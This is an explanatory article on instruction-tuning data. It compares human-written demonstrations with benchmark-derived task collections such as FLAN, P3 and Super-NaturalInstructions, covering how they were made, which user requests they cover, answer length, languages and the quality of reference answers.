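# Human-Written Demonstrations and Benchmark Task Collections as Training Data for Instruction-Following Models

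## What are the two kinds of data, and how is each made?

An instruction-following language model responds in text to requests written in ordinary language, such as a question, a request for a summary or the opening of a conversation. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Developers start with a base model, which is trained only to predict text, and train it further on a collection of requests paired with good answers.

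Today models often write those answers themselves, but the field first relied on two older sources. The first is human demonstrations, which are answers that people write from scratch to show the model how to handle a given sort of request. The second is benchmarks, which are sets of test items with stored answers that researchers built to score language software. Someone writes an instruction for a benchmark, a program attaches it to every item, and the stored answer (the reference answer) becomes the training answer. A task collection is a mix of many benchmarks converted in this way. The demonstration sets below hold tens of thousands of answers at most, while the task collections run to millions of records.

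### Supervised fine-tuning and its loss

A base model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its training text comes largely from the web, and some of that text looks like requests with answers. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, point to websites that contain only trivia questions and their answers. Still, predicting a web page is different from helping a user. Given only a question, a base model may well continue with a second question, because many web pages follow one question with another.

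Supervised fine-tuning is further training of the model to reproduce given answers to given requests. Write $x$ for the request, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer, and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns. The loss on one record, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

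The sum includes only the answer's tokens, but the request affects every term because the model predicts each answer token given the request. Sanh and colleagues train this way, maximizing the likelihood of the target text but not of the input.

The loss is lower when the model gives higher probability to the exact tokens in the answer. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, one at 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. If the whole answer is "yes", the loss has essentially one term. If the answer is a 300-token story, it has 300, each for the particular word that one writer happened to choose next. A different story that readers would like just as much gets no credit for its quality. The formula also doesn't measure truth, so training makes the model more likely to repeat a mistake in an answer, just as it does a correct statement.

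Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI found a gap between this loss and what people want. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they fine-tuned GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, on demonstrations for 16 epochs (full passes through the data). The loss on demonstrations kept out of training stopped improving after the first epoch, but they continued because further epochs raised people's ratings of the model's answers. The model may have been getting worse at predicting an unseen writer's exact words while getting better at answering.

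After supervised fine-tuning, developers may collect preference comparisons, in which people judge which of two answers to the same request is better. They train a second model on these judgements to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to push the original model towards answers that score highly.

### One record of each kind

Natural language inference is a standard benchmark task in which a system must decide whether one sentence follows from another. A benchmark stores each item as a premise, a hypothesis and a label, where 0 might mean "follows", 1 "undecided" and 2 "contradicts". A template, which is a reusable instruction with blanks, turns these fields into a request. Sanh and colleagues give this example: "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" A second template turns the label into the answer "yes", "maybe" or "no".

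For the demonstration, suppose a contractor receives a request for a short story about a bear at the beach. Ouyang and colleagues list a similar request among their examples, which researchers made up to resemble real users' requests. The item and the story in the table are invented examples.

| | Converted benchmark item | Human demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Premise: a woman is playing a violin in the park. Hypothesis: a woman is making music. Label: 0 | None |
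| Request | If a woman is playing a violin in the park is true, is it also true that a woman is making music? | Write a short story about a bear at the beach. |
| Training answer | yes | Bruno had never seen the sea. He came down through the pines one morning, sat on the wet sand and sneezed at the first wave... (and so on for 300 words) |
| Author of the request | A template writer, once for the whole benchmark | A user or a contractor, for this record |
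| Author of the answer | An annotator, when the benchmark was new | A contractor, for this record |

The request on the left is stiff English, as text from a template tends to be, but producing more like it took no human effort after the first item. A benchmark with half a million items yields half a million records from one template. The same item can also pass through other templates. One of them might reverse the task and ask for a sentence that follows from the premise, so that the hypothesis replaces "yes" as the training answer.

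Humans helped make both kinds of data. Crowd workers, who do small jobs online, labelled many of the benchmarks and sometimes wrote the sentences in them. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) invited contributors to draw on material from crowdsourcing experiments, such as workers' paraphrases of questions or their ratings of question quality, and to reuse the instructions the workers had followed.

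The two kinds of data differ in what workers produce and why. Benchmark annotators typically supply a label, a short answer or a rewritten sentence, so that researchers can compare the output of many systems with it. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public datasets favour tasks that automatic metrics can score easily. Demonstration writers supply the entire reply that a user should receive, so that the model can learn to imitate it.

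### How researchers build task collections

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, built the task collection used to fine-tune FLAN, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. Writing a large set of tasks from scratch would have taken too many resources, they explain, so they converted 62 existing research datasets from a public library. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, including inference, translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension, and wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reverse the task. For a dataset that labels film reviews as positive or negative, such a template asks for a review. During training, a program picks one of the ten templates at random for each item.

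Wei and colleagues also ended each classification request with a list of the permitted answers. Without this list, a model that answers in free text spreads its probability over "yes", "correct", "that follows" and other ways of agreeing, although the benchmark accepts only one of them.

To keep the largest datasets from dominating, they also used at most 30,000 training examples from each dataset. They sampled from each in proportion to its size, but treated any dataset with more than 3,000 examples as if it had 3,000. A dataset with 30,000 examples is therefore sampled as often as one with 3,000, and ten times as often as one with 300.

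Wei and colleagues used the clusters to test whether a model tuned on benchmarks had learned to follow instructions in general or only to do those benchmarks. This requires a held-out task, a type of task absent from training. They counted a dataset as unseen only if no dataset from its cluster had appeared in training, so they trained a separate model for each cluster they wanted to test. To check whether the templates mattered, they also trained models on bare inputs and outputs with no instructions, and these models did much worse on held-out tasks.

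Sanh and colleagues built their collection, for a model named T0, at about the same time. The FLAN team wrote its own templates, but Sanh and colleagues put out an open call, and 36 contributors from 24 institutions in eight countries wrote templates with a purpose-built editing tool. A template only had to be grammatical and understandable to a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task. The organisers encouraged varied styles, whether formal or playful, because nobody knew what made one wording work better than another. The resulting Public Pool of Prompts, or P3, held 2,073 templates for 177 English datasets when their paper was written, an average of nearly twelve per dataset. The T0 experiments used 62 of these datasets, covering twelve task types.

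The conversion sometimes altered the answers as well as the questions. Some reading-comprehension benchmarks store an answer as a position in the passage, for instance, and the organisers threw out templates that asked for such numbers. In the versions that they kept, the model has to copy out the words. Contributors could also reverse a task, say by asking for a document that fits a given summary. Sanh and colleagues trained on the reversed versions but left them out of their tests, because the original benchmarks offer no score to compare with. (They also kept natural language inference as a held-out task, so a record like the violin item above served to test T0 and never to train it.)

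Each instruction in Super-NaturalInstructions is meant as a complete definition of how to get from input to output, like one written for a new annotator, so the instructions are long. By Wang and colleagues' count, they average 57 words, compared with about 25 in P3 and about eight in FLAN. Each definition comes with an average of 2.8 correct examples and 2.4 incorrect ones, each with a short explanation of why it is right or wrong. Eighty-eight contributors, either researchers answering a public invitation or students doing a class project, assembled 1,616 tasks in 55 languages, with about five million items. Most of the material came from existing datasets and crowdsourcing projects, but contributors could also invent tasks simple enough to explain in a few sentences, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string.

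The checking was more thorough than for the earlier collections. An automatic test flagged duplicate items and imbalanced labels. One or two other contributors then reviewed the wording, and a typical submission went through four to six rounds over several days. Finally, crowd workers read the English tasks and reported anything unclear. Crowd workers can therefore contribute to a task collection twice, first by supplying answers and later by reviewing the instructions.

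The 1,616 tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions cover much less than 26 times the breadth of FLAN's 62 datasets, because a "task" in this lineage can be very narrow. Sanh and colleagues note that its predecessor drew its 61 tasks from only nine datasets, with writing a question and writing a wrong answer to it counted as separate tasks. Wang and colleagues group their 1,616 tasks into 76 types. To guard against overlap when they split the collection, they dropped every training task that shared a source dataset with a test task, which left 757 tasks for training in English.

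In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) describe Flan 2022, which merges earlier collections (the original FLAN data, an extended P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions) and adds further sets for reasoning, dialogue and programming. Flan 2022 contains 1,836 tasks and some 15 million examples, though they warn that each source collection defines a task differently.

Longpre and colleagues changed the form of the records more than the content, and most of the reference answers are still the ones annotators gave the original benchmarks. FLAN and T0 were trained almost entirely on requests that contain only an instruction. Flan 2022 mixes these with requests that also show a few solved examples ("few-shot" requests) and requests whose answers spell out the reasoning before the conclusion. Its templates vary in where the instruction appears, what separates the examples, and whether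 a multiple-choice question lists its options. Longpre and colleagues also reversed many more tasks, and tuned the weight of each source by leaving the sources out one at a time. In the final mixture, the old FLAN data and some new dialogue and programming tasks together have 46% of the weight, P3 has 28%, and Super-NaturalInstructions has 25%.

### How OpenAI collected demonstrations

The demonstrations that Ouyang and colleagues collected to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models became the pattern for several later sets. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates first took a screening test. The researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive (toxic, sexual, political and the like) and about how to rank several model answers to the same request. They also had each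 candidate write answers to a few delicate requests and graded the answers from 1 to 7. They used 75% agreement and an average grade of 6 as soft cutoffs. Finally, they asked which topics or cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge. The researchers described their final choice of contractors as subjective.

Before anyone could write answers there had to be requests, and here the team had a problem of order. Customers of plain GPT-3 seldom typed instructions, because GPT-3 did not follow them well. So the contractors wrote the first requests themselves, in three forms:

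- **Plain.** The contractor invents any task at all, with an eye to variety.
- **Few-shot.** The contractor writes an instruction together with several inputs and their answers, for example an instruction to give the sentiment of a tweet, then some tweets marked "Positive" or "Negative". From $K$ such pairs the team made $K$ training records, each with one pair as the thing to answer and the other $K-1$ as examples in the request.
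- **User-based.** The contractor writes a request to fit a use that somebody had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI trained a first model on this material and released it for trial in early 2021. Customers then began typing instructions, which the team collected from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models. A notice there warned users that their requests might be used as training data. The team removed personal information and near-duplicates, and kept at most 200 requests per user. Contractors also answered these requests. They had to work out what the user wanted, skip the request if that was very unclear, and put helpfulness first where it conflicted with other aims.

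The final set had about 13,000 training requests. Contractors, who also wrote the answers, wrote 11,295 of the requests, or nearly nine in ten, and customers wrote 1,430. Many of the contractors' requests are variations on one another, since the team built several records from a single instruction by swapping the few-shot examples around it. Most of the answers are short. The median demonstration is 18 tokens long, perhaps a dozen words, for contractors' requests and 39 tokens for customers' requests. A quarter of the demonstrations for contractors' requests are nine tokens or fewer.

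A 300-word bear story is therefore rare in this set. A tweet with the answer "Positive" is more typical, and is hard to tell from a converted benchmark item. The two kinds of data overlap among short records, and the contrast in the table above holds better for open-ended requests, which have many acceptable answers, than for other requests.

### Demonstrations from employees, volunteers and annotators

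OpenAI kept its demonstrations private. In 2023 three other organisations published sets of their own, and each found its writers in a different place.

According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), the software company Databricks asked its 5,000 employees for questions with answers, summaries, creative prose and whatever else might be useful. They produced more than 15,000 records, by VentureBeat's count in *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, the first open, instruction-following LLM for commercial use*, and the company used them to train a model named Dolly 2.0. The dataset's entry in the catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists seven categories of request that Databricks took from the InstructGPT paper, and a licence that permits commercial use. The dataset's selling point was that employees wrote the answers. Willison,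 in *Free Dolly*, contrasts it with the datasets behind other recent models, whose makers had derived their training data from GPT-3.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 13,500 volunteers contributed through a website to OpenAssistant, a project run by open-source developers. The site split the work into single steps, so nobody had to write a whole conversation. One volunteer might write an opening request, several others might each reply to it as the assistant, and others might follow up on any of those replies. The messages form a tree that branches wherever a message has more than one reply, and every path from the root is a possible conversation. Other volunteers graded the messages and ranked competing replies, so the dataset contains preference comparisons as well as demonstrations.

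No employer supervised these writers, and the project used points and leaderboards to maintain quality. Volunteers earned more for an assistant reply than for an opening request because replies often required outside research. They received part of the credit only if other people later ranked the reply highly. Moderators had a "Trollboard" that listed the users with the most complaints against them.

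The collection contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, but much of it has little use as demonstrations. Volunteers preferred writing opening requests, and 52,159 of the 66,497 trees contain only an opening request with no reply. The organisers count 10,968 trees as complete, containing 92,365 messages, and recommend those for training. A small number of very active users wrote a large share of the text. The full set also includes 8,576 messages that the organisers mark as synthetic, and they concede that some volunteers may have used automated means to enter others.

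The last of the three is No Robots, released in 2023 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* lists 10,000 requests with answers, 9,500 of them for training, and credits them to "skilled human annotators". Its makers modelled the dataset on the InstructGPT data, and each category's share of the requests is almost the same as Ouyang and colleagues report for their customers' requests, except that coding replaces "other". Most records are a single request with a single answer, but the sample on the card is a short conversation with a chatbot named Bunny, which is instructed to stutter and doubt itself. The annotator answers three factual questions as Bunny, with a stammer and a disclaimer each time. The card gives no other information about the annotators, and its fields for their identity and the annotation process are still blank.

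## Which requests does each kind cover?

Contractors working for Ouyang and colleagues sorted requests from OpenAI's customers into ten categories, providing an early record of what people want from an instruction-following model. The table shows each category's share of requests and the closest match among FLAN's twelve task clusters.

| Category of request | Share | Nearest FLAN cluster |
|---|---|---|
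| Generation (stories, essays, outlines) | 45.6% | None, apart from some reversed templates |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Closed-book question answering |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | None |
| Chat | 8.4% | None |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Paraphrase and translation, in part |
| Summarisation | 4.2% | Summarisation |
| Classification | 3.5% | Sentiment analysis, inference, paraphrase |
| Other | 3.5% | None |
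| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Reading comprehension |
| Extraction | 1.9% | Reading comprehension, roughly |

The names are confusing because a question without a source text, such as one about the capital of California, is "open" in OpenAI's list but "closed-book" to benchmark researchers. OpenAI's "closed" questions come with a passage or a list of options.

About 25% of these requests have a close counterpart in the clusters: 15% are questions, 4% summaries, 4% classifications and 2% extractions, with rounding. Of the other 75%, which have no close counterpart, about 46 percentage points are requests for new text, 11 for ideas and 8 for conversation. The remaining 10 are rewriting and miscellaneous requests.

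The figure of 25 could be lower, because it includes open-ended questions such as "Who was the best human who ever lived?", one of the samples that Ouyang and colleagues print, and no benchmark could store a correct answer to that. It could also be higher, because some rewriting jobs are close to paraphrase or translation, and FLAN's reversed templates do ask for a little new text. A generous count would add all the rewriting and reach 31. FLAN also has a whole cluster for a task that few customers seem likely to request, coreference resolution (working out which person or thing a pronoun refers to).

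### Why benchmarks favour some tasks

Researchers build benchmarks to compare systems, often on thousands of items, and want to rerun them whenever a new system appears. Paying people to read every output would be slow and expensive, so researchers prefer tasks that a program can grade. If the stored answer is "yes", the program only has to check whether the model's output is also "yes". For a translation or a summary, it can count the words and phrases that the output shares with the reference answer. This grade is rough, and it is unfairly low for a good translation that uses different words.

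Overlap with a reference answer gives almost no information about the quality of the story about a bear at the beach, because two excellent stories might have little else in common. A person or a language model has to judge the story instead. Ouyang and colleagues accordingly list classification and question answering as the tasks that public datasets capture, and add summarisation and translation only "to a certain extent".

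Nobody chose the tasks in benchmark collections with training in mind, and templates can do little about this because they reword the instruction but don't change the stored answer. Ouyang and colleagues add that these collections also match users' requests poorly because it is hard to build public datasets with a wide variety of the inputs that real users care about. A dataset of thousands of film reviews, for example, contains only one kind of input.

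Benchmarks from after 2022 show the same tendency. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) finds that most public benchmarks concentrate on code, mathematics and factual recall, with little on tasks such as adjusting a text's tone or summarising a policy. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) finds that multiple-choice tasks make up 32% of the tasks in HELM, 71% of those OpenAI reported for GPT-4, and 79% of those in the OpenLLM leaderboard. It estimates that only 7.2% of the queries in a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations ask the model to evaluate or compare something, the nearest equivalent to a multiple-choice question.

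These sets are for testing models, but anyone building a new task collection would also draw from them. The paper estimates that over 90% of queries call for generated text, which makes the mismatch between queries and benchmarks look larger than it is. The estimate counts explanations as generated text, and an explanation can contain a fact that a benchmark also stores, though the benchmark lacks the explanation around it.

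### What contractors thought to ask

Human demonstrations can cover any request that somebody thinks of. Contractors thought of most of the requests in OpenAI's demonstrations. Customers supplied the rest, at an average of 1.65 requests each, so they numbered fewer than 900 people or firms. The contractors were also a small and fairly narrow group. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most were from the United States or Southeast Asia.

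There is a way to see what they left out. Ouyang and colleagues also collected requests for preference comparisons, and customers typed 80% of the training requests in that set, against 11% in the demonstration set. Contractors labelled features of the requests in both:

| Feature of the request | Demonstration set | Comparison set |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| Asks for a moral judgement | 0.3% | 1.1% |
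| Ambiguous | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Answer must rest on supplied information | 27.4% | 19.4% |

The labels changed over the course of the project, so the smaller differences may mean little, but the gap in sensitive content is too large to dismiss. People asked to invent a task seem to choose less sensitive subjects and write more clearly than customers do. More surprisingly, the last row shows that the contractors' requests included the necessary information more often than the customers' did. In this respect they were closer to the items in a reading-comprehension benchmark, which also supply the information needed to answer.

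The categories in Dolly and No Robots come from the InstructGPT paper, and No Robots also matches the paper's proportion of requests in each category. Matching these proportions gives a dataset the large share of open-ended requests that FLAN lacks, but it also ties the dataset to what one company's customers wanted from an early model. Those customers were probably not typical of the people who use chatbots now.

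### The length of requests and answers

Converted benchmark items also differ in length from human-written demonstrations. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, measured the average length of requests and answers in a dozen training sets, using a sample of 100,000 records for the largest collections. In the table, Flan V2 is the merged Flan 2022 collection. ShareGPT consists of conversations that users of ChatGPT and similar models chose to share, so its requests come from people and its answers from models.

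| Dataset | Average request length | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 | 355.7 | 31.2 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 291.1 | 38.7 |
| Dolly | 118.1 | 91.3 |
| OpenAssistant | 34.8 | 212.5 |
| ShareGPT | 71.0 | 357.8 |

A Flan V2 request is about eleven times as long as its answer. In OpenAssistant the answer is six times as long as the request, and in ShareGPT five times. Dolly falls in between, perhaps because some of its categories, such as summarisation, need a passage in the request.

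Benchmark requests are long because they include so much material. A reading-comprehension item includes its passage, the instruction may define the task in full, and a few-shot request adds several solved examples.

It would be tidy if all human demonstrations had the opposite shape, but OpenAI's do not. The requests that its contractors wrote average 437 tokens and the answers 38, which is almost the same ratio as in Flan V2. The cause is again few-shot examples. Customers' requests in the same set average 153 tokens, with answers of 88. So the contrast in length is really between few-shot or passage-based records and plain requests, and a set of demonstrations can fall on either side of it. (Answer length turns out to matter for how a tuned model behaves, which a later section takes up.)

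Real requests tend to be short. In the test set that Ouyang and colleagues drew from customers, the median request is 49 tokens, although a few very long ones raise the average to 115. Requests for programming help also tend to be brief. *RealSWE* (2026) compares 718 requests that people typed to coding assistants with 1,229 problem statements from two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. Some 88% of the real requests give little more than the problem or the feature wanted, like "Server crashes on empty input, fix it." Only 7% of the benchmark's statements give so little, and the rest often include steps to reproduce the fault or details of the environment. A model trained only on the benchmark's statements would get little practice at inferring what a brief request leaves out.

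Every record in Flan V2 and Dolly is a single exchange, while records average 1.6 exchanges in OpenAssistant and 3.2 in ShareGPT. So people using these systems for themselves often send a follow-up, and most of the early training sets had no examples of how to handle one.

### What people ask chatbots now

The 2022 contrast still broadly holds, but the largest group of requests without a benchmark counterpart is now requests for advice rather than requests for new text. The main evidence is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations between May 2024 and June 2025.

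Out of every 100 messages in mid-2025, about 29 were requests for practical guidance, including teaching, how-to advice and ideas. Another 24 were requests for information, and 24 were about writing. About two-thirds of the writing requests, or roughly 16, were for edits, translations or summaries of text the user supplied, and the other eight were for new text. Seven messages involved images or other media, and five were requests for technical help.

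If every request for information, every change to existing text and all technical help count as having a counterpart in some benchmark, benchmarks cover about 45% of messages in the 2025 data, compared with 31% of requests on a similarly generous count for 2022. This doesn't show that people's habits moved closer to benchmark tasks, because the 2022 figures cover requests from customers trying out a developer's tool, which contractors sorted into ten categories, while the 2025 figures cover messages from the general public, which a model sorted into 24. The mix also shifts quickly within the later data. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages in a single year, while information-seeking rose from 14% to 24%.

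A stored answer is least useful for the other 55, and Chatterji and colleagues' definitions help explain why. They define information as content that should be the same for every user, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. Practical guidance depends on the person, such as a training plan for a particular runner's goals and fitness. A benchmark can store the qualifying times, but it would need a different reference training plan for each runner, and even then there would be many other good plans.

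A request on the same topic as a benchmark may not match it either. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compares climate benchmarks with real conversations on the subject and finds that the benchmarks emphasize science and looking up facts, while users want structured explanations of knowledge they can apply. The study covers only one subject, and its users had agreed to share their conversations, so they may not be typical. Still, it suggests that the count of 45 overstates how well benchmarks cover users' requests.

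Demonstration sets modelled on the 2022 categories also no longer match current use. Contractors marked only 3.9% of the requests in OpenAI's 2022 test set as asking for advice. In the 2025 data, how-to advice alone makes up 8.5% of messages and tutoring another 10.2%. The categories are not strictly comparable, but a set built to the older proportions probably has too few examples of tutoring and how-to advice. It would also have no images, and neither does FLAN, which consists entirely of text datasets. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia makes up 7.8% of messages and is the fastest-growing use, though guidance, writing and information-seeking are still more common.

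These results depend heavily on whose conversations are sampled. Programming accounts for 4.2% of the messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified, but they cite a figure of 33% for work-related conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model. OpenAI warns that its *Signals individual data* (2026), which continues the series to September 2026, probably understates business and technical use because it leaves out business accounts and the company's coding tool, Codex. WildChat is a public set of logs from people who got free access to a chatbot in return for letting researchers record their conversations. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) found that most of WildChat's 37,845 Australian conversations were work-related and that translation, an old benchmark task, was the most common specific category.

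In India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 1,252 people gave their entire ChatGPT histories to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which has the same main title as the 2025 study. Personal matters make up 55–64% of conversations in each country. Over three years, conversations in which users mainly express themselves, without asking for anything in particular, rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more. Chatterji and colleagues put such messages at 11%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's participants were paid online workers, two-thirds of them men, so their habits don't represent those of whole countries. But if this use is growing, it is the one benchmarks cover least, because a remark about one's own life has no reference answer. Demonstrations can cover it, at least in principle. In one of the chat requests that Ouyang and colleagues print, a user says they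 feel "kind of down today".

### Languages

The early data is overwhelmingly English. Ouyang and colleagues ran a language detector on about 110,000 requests from all stages of their training, and it classified 96% as English. They suspect the true share is 99% or more, because the detector makes mistakes. Even at 96%, fewer than 5,000 requests are spread across at least 20 other languages, including Swahili and Tibetan.

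FLAN's translation cluster contains other languages, but a typical record asks in English for an English sentence to be translated into French. Such records train the model to produce French on request, but not to respond to a French speaker who asks for help in French.

A task collection such as Super-NaturalInstructions can add a language if researchers have already built a benchmark in it, while a demonstration project such as OpenAssistant needs speakers who are willing to write. The number of languages in a dataset is a poor guide to whether the requests in each are ones its speakers would make. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that health questions were prominent in India and Brazil, religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, and Urdu–English translation in Pakistan. Of these, translation fits most easily into a benchmark.

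A model can sometimes handle requests of a kind that is rare in its fine-tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues describe non-English and code requests as very rare in InstructGPT's fine-tuning data, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages and could summarise code and answer questions about it. The base model's web text presumably included both code and other languages, and some of what the model learned about following instructions from English requests carried over. It was unreliable, though, and sometimes replied in English to a request in another language.

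## How good are the answers in each kind?

A training answer can be good in one way and bad in another. In the violin item above, "yes" is correct, because a woman playing a violin is making music, but it is incomplete, because it gives no reason. It fits the request if the user wants a one-word verdict, but not if they want an explanation. Its style may also be inconsistent with the rest of the training set, where another template might turn the same label into "true" or "it follows".

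Judging the answers means checking whether each one is correct, contains everything the user needs, matches the others in style, and suits the request.

### Wrong labels and bad questions in benchmarks

Benchmarks should do best on correctness, since most of their items have a single right answer, and for short answers they mostly do. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten popular image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm compared each label with a trained model's predictions and flagged the doubtful ones. Five crowd workers then examined each flagged item, or each of a sample in the two largest datasets, and the researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels were errors by this standard. The average error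 rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3%. For the three text datasets, it was 1.1% (newsgroup posts), 2.9% (IMDB film reviews) and 3.9% (Amazon product reviews).

These low figures include many labels that are not clearly wrong. Of the 725 errors in the IMDB set, the workers agreed on the opposite label for only 173 and reached no majority on the other 552, presumably because many of those reviews were mixed. Clear mistakes make up about 0.7% of the 25,000 reviews, not counting any the algorithm missed.

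The rates are much higher if bad questions count as well as bad answers. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models, then inspected by hand every item on which at least one model's answer differed from the stored one. They report errors in 5% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and flaws in up to 30% of the items in reading-comprehension benchmarks. Their counts of rejected questions imply somewhat higher rates. In the fourteen benchmarks without images, they rejected 310 of 3,062 questions as badly written but corrected the stored answer to only 26.

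One question with a wrong stored answer describes 14 bags containing 28 cookies in total and asks how many bags of cookies there are. The stored answer is 2, which is the number of cookies in each bag. One badly written question asks what the gender income inequality in Bahrain *isn't*. The benchmark needed questions that its passages could not answer, and a crowd worker made this one by changing "is" to "isn't".

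These flaws probably do less harm in training than in testing. Vendrow and colleagues trace most of the reading-comprehension problems to questions with more acceptable answers than anyone could list. A test program will mark some of those answers wrong, but the stored answer can still be a good training example. The Bahrain question may not do much damage either, since "unanswerable" is a reasonable reply to a question that makes no sense.

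The answers in task collections may be worse than those in the two studies, though, because both studies looked mainly at test items. Task collections draw on training items, which benchmark builders have less reason to check carefully.

### Reference summaries of news

Longer reference answers can be much worse than labels, and news summaries are a well-studied case. The two standard benchmarks, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, have hundreds of thousands of summaries between them, all taken from text already on news websites. For CNN/DailyMail, researchers used the bullet-point highlights that accompany each article. For XSum, they used the opening sentence of each BBC article as the summary and the rest as the article to summarise. The opening sentence often contains a name or figure that appears nowhere else in the article, so the remaining text may not support the summary.

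Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, asked crowd workers to rate these references alongside summaries by ten language models and two specialised summarisers. The study used 100 articles from each benchmark and three raters for every model summary. The raters judged whether each summary was faithful, meaning that the article supports what it states, and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

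The researchers also tested how well people write summaries on request. They hired six freelance writers who had experience with blog posts or product descriptions and had passed a qualifying round. They gave each of 100 articles to three of the writers and asked for summaries of about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. The model in the table is Instruct Davinci, a 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, which received an instruction but no examples.

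| Summaries | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail references | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| XSum references | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Instruct Davinci, both benchmarks | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| Freelance writers, both benchmarks | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |

Raters found nearly two-thirds of the XSum references unfaithful to the article. The CNN/DailyMail references are more accurate but read badly, because they are bullet points run together. One about a £140,000 Hermès handbag doesn't mention the brand until its last sentence. Most of the automatic systems scored better than the references.

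A model that imitates such answers picks up their faults. When Zhang and colleagues showed Instruct Davinci five XSum references as examples, the share of its summaries that raters found faithful fell from 97% to 77%, although coherence rose. The two specialised summarisers, which other researchers had fine-tuned on the references, scored 57% and 58% for faithfulness on XSum.

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, tested how readers judge summaries from models trained on these references. Three systems each summarised 100 new articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. BRIO was a specialised summariser trained on the references of one benchmark at a time, T0 was the model trained on a task collection, and the third was the same version of InstructGPT that Zhang and colleagues used. For each article, three crowd workers picked the best and worst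 summaries, with ties allowed, based on what they would like to see while browsing the web. The table gives the percentage of articles on which a majority picked each system.

| System | Best, CNN | Worst, CNN | Best, BBC | Worst, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |
| InstructGPT | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |

This is weaker evidence about the references than the ratings are, because nobody rated the references and the InstructGPT model was much bigger than the other two. On the other hand, the researchers helped BRIO by replacing its very poor first outputs, such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus", before any reader saw them. They did this for about 30% of the BBC articles. The readers' complaints also match the known faults of the data. Readers most often rejected BRIO's BBC summaries for misleading or incorrect information,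 and T0's CNN summaries for being too short and missing key points.

The two benchmarks also differ in style. Goyal and colleagues found that CNN references average 46 words, about 17% of which don't appear in the article, while XSum references average 23 words, about 36% of which don't. A task collection that includes both contains two quite different kinds of summary, and unless the template specifies a length, the instruction doesn't indicate which kind the model should produce.

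Some researchers have since stopped using the original references even for testing. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, a 2025 paper, replaces them with model-written summaries. But news may be an unusually bad case, because nobody wrote these references in response to a request. The professional translations in translation benchmarks were at least written as translations.

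### How far people agree about a good answer

The freelance writers' summaries were far better than the reference summaries, but no better than Instruct Davinci's. Zhang and colleagues asked six annotators to compare 100 pairs of summaries, each with one by a freelancer and one by the model, without knowing which was which. Overall, the annotators preferred the freelancers' summaries and the model's about equally often.

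The annotators also hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. People don't necessarily write the kind of answer they like to read. One annotator, who had also been among the writers, rephrased the articles heavily, but preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time even though the model tended to copy phrases.

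Most demonstrations have no stored answer to check against, so researchers often measure agreement instead. OpenAI's contractors, who had passed a screening test, agreed with each other on which of two answers was better 72.6% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same suppliers without the test, and its members agreed 77.3% of the time. The test may have improved the contractors' work in other ways, but there is no sign that it made them more consistent.

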